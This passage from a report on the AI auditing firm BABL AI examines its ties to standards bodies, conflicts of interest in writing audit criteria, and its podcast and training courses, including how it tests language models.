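Brown is ForHumanity's "Fellow – Bias & Audit", though ForHumanity lists no dates or duties for the title. BABL AI's lead auditors hold ForHumanity's certificate, and Emily Brown was studying for certificates from both organisations when she joined as marketing advisor, according to *Emily Brown Joins BABL AI as Senior Marketing Advisor* (Werner, 2025). The two organisations also compete, because both train auditors. Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity won funding in the same December 2022 round to develop a 30-hour course on audits under the EU AI Act. In the project description, ForHumanity commits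 to keeping auditors independent of those who prepare a company for its audit. BABL AI sells both audits and audit preparation, and a firm with so few people may find it hard to keep them separate.

Brown was also a founding member of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. *BABL AI's CEO, Dr. Shea Brown, helps Establish International Association* (Werner, 2023) reports that the founders established it at a conference in Barcelona on 8–10 November 2022. The founders included the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury, the mathematician and author Cathy O'Neil and Gemma Galdón, who has written about audits of hiring systems. The association planned to certify auditors, hold conferences and define good practice. However, Recker (2024) called it "newly formed" in a podcast notice from January 2024. The founders may have agreed on it in Barcelona and launched it about a year later.

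BABL AI's third tie is to the consortium of the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The consortium started with more than 200 organisations, which were to help develop guidance on testing AI and managing its risks, so membership did not set the firm apart. The firm's description of itself in *BABL AI*, an entry on the digital certificate site Credly, mentions the membership but not what the firm contributed. It also uses the institute's old name. The Department of Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and gave it a new remit.

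### Auditors who write the standards

These ties involve Brown in several stages of the process. He has advised on AI regulation in the United States and the EU, according to a speaker biography from GRC World Forums. He belongs to two bodies that work on audit standards, and his firm audits companies against such standards. Lam and colleagues cite criteria for Local Law 144 that Brown and Carrier helped write. In *The BABL Way*, the firm says it expects other auditors "and even legislators" to look to it for best practices.

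One argument for this is that there are few alternatives. Legislators have ordered audits before there was a profession to perform them. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) makes this complaint about a new AI safety law in Illinois. Someone has to turn such a law into requirements that an auditor can check against evidence, and people who have done audits know what evidence companies can produce. Lam and colleagues, for example, added a requirement that companies make a particular person or group accountable for bias, partly because in their experience companies that hadn't done so did not manage the risks well. Experts also disagree about basic matters such as how to measure fairness. Whoever writes a standard has to choose, and an auditor can at least tell which choices would work in practice.

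The danger is that the people with the most to gain will shape the rules. Lam and colleagues call such concerns "warranted" and note that in financial auditing an independent board maintains the standards. BABL AI's criteria demand more than the New York law does, which counts against the worry that auditors will write lenient rules for their clients. But a standard can serve the firm that writes it in other ways. The fourteen criteria assume indirect verification, which suits BABL AI's costs and liability. A firm that specialised in direct testing might have written different criteria and defended them just as sincerely.

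Publishing the criteria helps, but approval by people who do not sell audits would help more. In the United States, the accountants' professional body wrote the standards for auditing listed companies until 2002, when Congress gave the job to a new oversight board after the Enron accounting scandal. Belsky reports that it is still unclear who would oversee the auditors under the two California bills.

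## The podcast and the training courses

BABL AI's podcast, *Lunchtime BABLing*, and the online courses the firm promotes there reach people who will never hire an auditor. Brown hosts the podcast and Recker publishes it. It covers algorithmic bias, auditing, governance and the ethics of AI, according to its feed, *Lunchtime BABLing with Dr. Shea Brown* (Recker and Brown, 2022). Brown and Recker had released 73 episodes by 23 March 2026, most between 20 minutes and an hour long.

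### From webinars to a podcast

The first episode came out on 10 September 2022. In it, Brown explained New York's hiring law and called the series "The Algorithmic Bias Podcast". The series probably took its present name, *Lunchtime BABLing*, when a run of webinars began that autumn. Recker (2023) counts episode 5 as the fourth in a "weekly mini-webinar series", so the webinars would have begun with the second episode. Brown was using the new name by 11 December 2022.

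Brown kept the webinar format for a while. In March 2023 he cut much of the audience's question time from an episode because the session had run so long, and a year later he released nearly an hour of live questions about careers in AI ethics.

Seven episodes appeared in 2022, 20 in 2023, 23 in 2024, 20 in 2025 and three in early 2026. The podcast seems to have stopped after that, at least for a few months. In late July 2026, Werner's (2025) notice of episode 55 was at the top of the fourth page of the company's podcast archive. The archive shows six notices per page, so episode 73 must still have been the newest. But Brown had also taken breaks of more than five months in 2023 and nearly four months in 2025, so this may have been another break.

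### What the episodes cover

Five of the first eight episodes are about Local Law 144. The table sorts the 66 episodes since January 2023 by main subject. Some episodes would fit under two headings, so the smaller differences between counts mean little.

| Main subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's law and hiring tools | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Other laws and standards | 4 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 19 |
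| Auditing, testing and technical risks | 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| Careers, jobs and training | 5 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 16 |
| Business use of AI | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Other | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| All | 20 | 23 | 20 | 3 | 66 |

Brown followed the New York law closely while the city was still writing the rules. He went through the December 2022 changes on 1 January 2023, and on 21 April he explained the final rules and the new July start date. In July 2024, he and Bryan Ilg, the head of sales, advised employers on their second yearly audit. They discussed when to use data from a tool's real applicants and when to use test data. Gerchick and colleagues later criticised the use of test data in one of BABL AI's audits.

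In 2024 the podcast turned to other laws. Six of that year's episodes deal mainly with the EU AI Act, and others with Colorado's AI law, rules for insurers, NIST's risk management framework, and ISO/IEC 42001. The company's services spread beyond New York in roughly the same period.

Careers and jobs became the largest group in 2025, and the tone changed. In October 2024, Brown and Recker had asked whether talk of mass job losses was overdone, citing the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would heavily affect only 5% of jobs. In November 2025, they gave practical advice to listeners who had lost their jobs or expected to.

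### Testing a language model

Some episodes cover the firm's methods in detail. In March 2023 Brown spent 65 minutes on the difference between a direct engagement, in which the auditor measures the system, and an attestation engagement, which relies on indirect verification. He took his examples of attestation from BABL AI's audit for Local Law 144. Listeners could learn the firm's method four months before the law took effect, and well before Lam and colleagues published it.

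Two weeks later he interviewed Jiahao Chen, a data scientist who had founded the consultancy Responsible Artificial Intelligence LLC. They discussed whether ChatGPT reasons, whether we can learn anything about such a system from tests of human intelligence, and how a business can find out if one is safe to use. They also compared black-box testing, in which the tester sees only the inputs and outputs, with white-box testing, in which the tester can look inside the model. A company that rents a model from its developer usually cannot give an auditor the access needed for white-box testing.

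Brown returned to the problem on 7 April 2025 in an episode on the safety of large language models. An auditor can compare the scores a conventional hiring tool gives men and women, but a language model produces text, which can change with slight differences in the wording of the request. Many developers rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Brown recommends starting with the system's particular use and its risks rather than waiting for a perfect standard.

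His starting point is BABL AI's CIDA scheme, short for Context, Input, Decision, Action. Recker and Brown name the four parts without defining them, but an invented example shows how they could work. Suppose an employer provides a chatbot that answers questions about parental leave:

- The context is the leave policy, the law, and the employees who depend on the answers.
- The input is an employee's question, together with any documents the software looks up.
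- The decision is the chatbot's answer, for instance that the employee does not qualify.
- The action is what happens next. The employee may give up, or may ask someone in human resources to check.

A wrong answer does far more harm if the employee gives up, so the tester cannot judge the risk from the chatbot's text alone. Brown made a similar point about loan officers in the 2021 framework.

He also tells testers to think in terms of "parameter spaces", meaning all the combinations of conditions under which a system might operate. If the chatbot has to handle six types of employee, five languages, ten kinds of question and four versions of the policy, there are 6 × 5 × 10 × 4 = 1,200 combinations. Adding a condition with ten possible values makes 12,000, and someone has to judge the answers. Testers use the risk assessment to decide where to concentrate. If the worst risk is that the chatbot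 misleads people who write poor English, many of the tests should cover those users. The company then documents which behaviour could cause each risk and which test checks for it, so an auditor can see at once if a serious risk has no test.

The firm's early assessments took the same approach, with the ranking of harms determining the tests for bias. Neither method tests for risks that nobody has thought of. Benchmarks written by outsiders may catch some of those risks, which is a reason to use them as well.

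### The auditor certification

BABL AI announced its main course, the AI & Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program, in March 2023 and started it on 8 May, two months before New York's audit requirement took effect. The company sells its training partly under the name The Algorithmic Bias Lab. The programme has five courses:

1. Algorithms, AI and machine learning
2. Algorithmic risk and impact assessments
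3. AI governance and risk management
4. Bias, accuracy and the statistics of AI testing
5. Algorithm auditing and assurance

The second, third and fourth of the five subjects match the three groups of criteria in BABL AI's audit for Local Law 144: risk assessment, governance and disparate impact. Brown presented the five subjects as the minimum for anyone who wanted to do the kinds of audits BABL AI performs, and added that an auditor needs "way more" than five skills.

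Students also complete a capstone, a final project that can involve a language model or other generative AI. Mert Çuhadaroğlu, who manages the programme from Istanbul, reviews these projects. He worked in banking, career coaching and publishing before moving into AI ethics. In December 2025, he and Brown discussed on the podcast how the certificate compares with others in the industry and whether students need a technical background. Both men work for the company that sells the certificate, so their comparison is not independent.

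### Later courses and the bootcamp

The newer courses reflect the law and market demand. From February 2025 the EU AI Act required companies that provide or use AI systems to make sure their staff understood AI well enough. BABL AI launched a course for the general workforce three months earlier. It also offered courses on the act's requirements for high-risk systems and for quality management. By the end of 2025 it had added certifications in AI governance for business professionals and in AI for legal professionals.

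For the business certification, Brown devised a five-step method called VALUE, which he presented in May 2025. A manager visualizes the company's operations, asks the right questions, links the answers to what AI can do, understands feasibility and risk, then experiments and evaluates. VALUE starts with what the company wants to gain and considers risk at the fourth step, whereas the 2021 framework started with the people a system might harm. That is reasonable for managers deciding whether to buy a tool, but it is a different subject from the one the firm became known for.

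The five-week bootcamp announced in February 2026 is more technical. It teaches testing, evaluation and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Participants start with a use of AI, write a test plan, run the tests and draw conclusions an auditor could rely on. Brown limited the first group to about 30 people who already knew the basics of AI auditing or governance, and planned to turn the bootcamp into another certification. He distinguishes testing from auditing. Graduates would be able to run the tests that BABL AI's auditors normally only review, or at least spot bad ones.

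It is hard to tell how important the courses are to the business. Recker and Brown advertise discounts but no prices, and since March 2025 they have also advertised a subscription. They give no enrolment or graduate numbers, so the bootcamp's limit of 30 is the only indication of size. Apart from the firm's own recruits, the named graduates include Ezra Schwartz, a design consultant whom Brown interviewed in February 2025.

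### Public explanation and marketing

The podcast is useful to people who never pay BABL AI. An employer could have used it to follow the New York rules from draft to enforcement, and a student could have learned what an attestation audit is. Recker has also taught free introductory courses on responsible AI and the EU AI Act. Some of the careers advice runs against the company's interest in selling certificates. In June 2025, Brown, Recker and Ilg warned listeners that entering AI governance takes a long time and isn't a quick way to profit from a certification.

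The podcast is also plainly marketing. Nine episode descriptions between October 2023 and March 2025 offer listeners 20% off the courses. Ilg, who works in sales, took part in 18 of the 43 episodes released in 2024 and 2025. Three of the five latest episodes are mainly about things the company sells: the bootcamp, the auditor certification, and a service that gives clients ongoing help with AI compliance.

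The two purposes can coexist, but the seller of a course on a law has a reason to make the law sound important. The description of Brown's February 2024 episode on global regulation, for example, claims that the EU AI Act can guide companies through 95% of AI compliance challenges worldwide, but gives no basis for the number. The episode notes can also get the law wrong. Those for a February 2025 episode refer to the act's prohibition of "high-risk AI practices", but the act bans a short list of practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and allows high-risk systems under conditions. Brown may well have put it correctly in the recording, but a compliance officer would be safer checking the act itself.

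The choice of guests raises a similar question. Ryan Carrier came on the podcast in February 2023 to talk about ForHumanity, where Brown is a fellow, but the episode notes do not mention the fellowship. A week later Brown interviewed Frida Polli, the founder of pymetrics and by then chief data science officer at Harver, about the use and regulation of AI in hiring. BABL AI's audit of Harver's test is dated July 2025, and the episode notes do not indicate whether Harver was already a client in 2023.

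Brown also does outreach in a personal capacity through his other podcast, *Irresponsible AI*. His co-host, Upol Ehsan, does not work for BABL AI and can question him as an outsider. Still, Brown's answer to the question about Rite Aid gave BABL AI some publicity.
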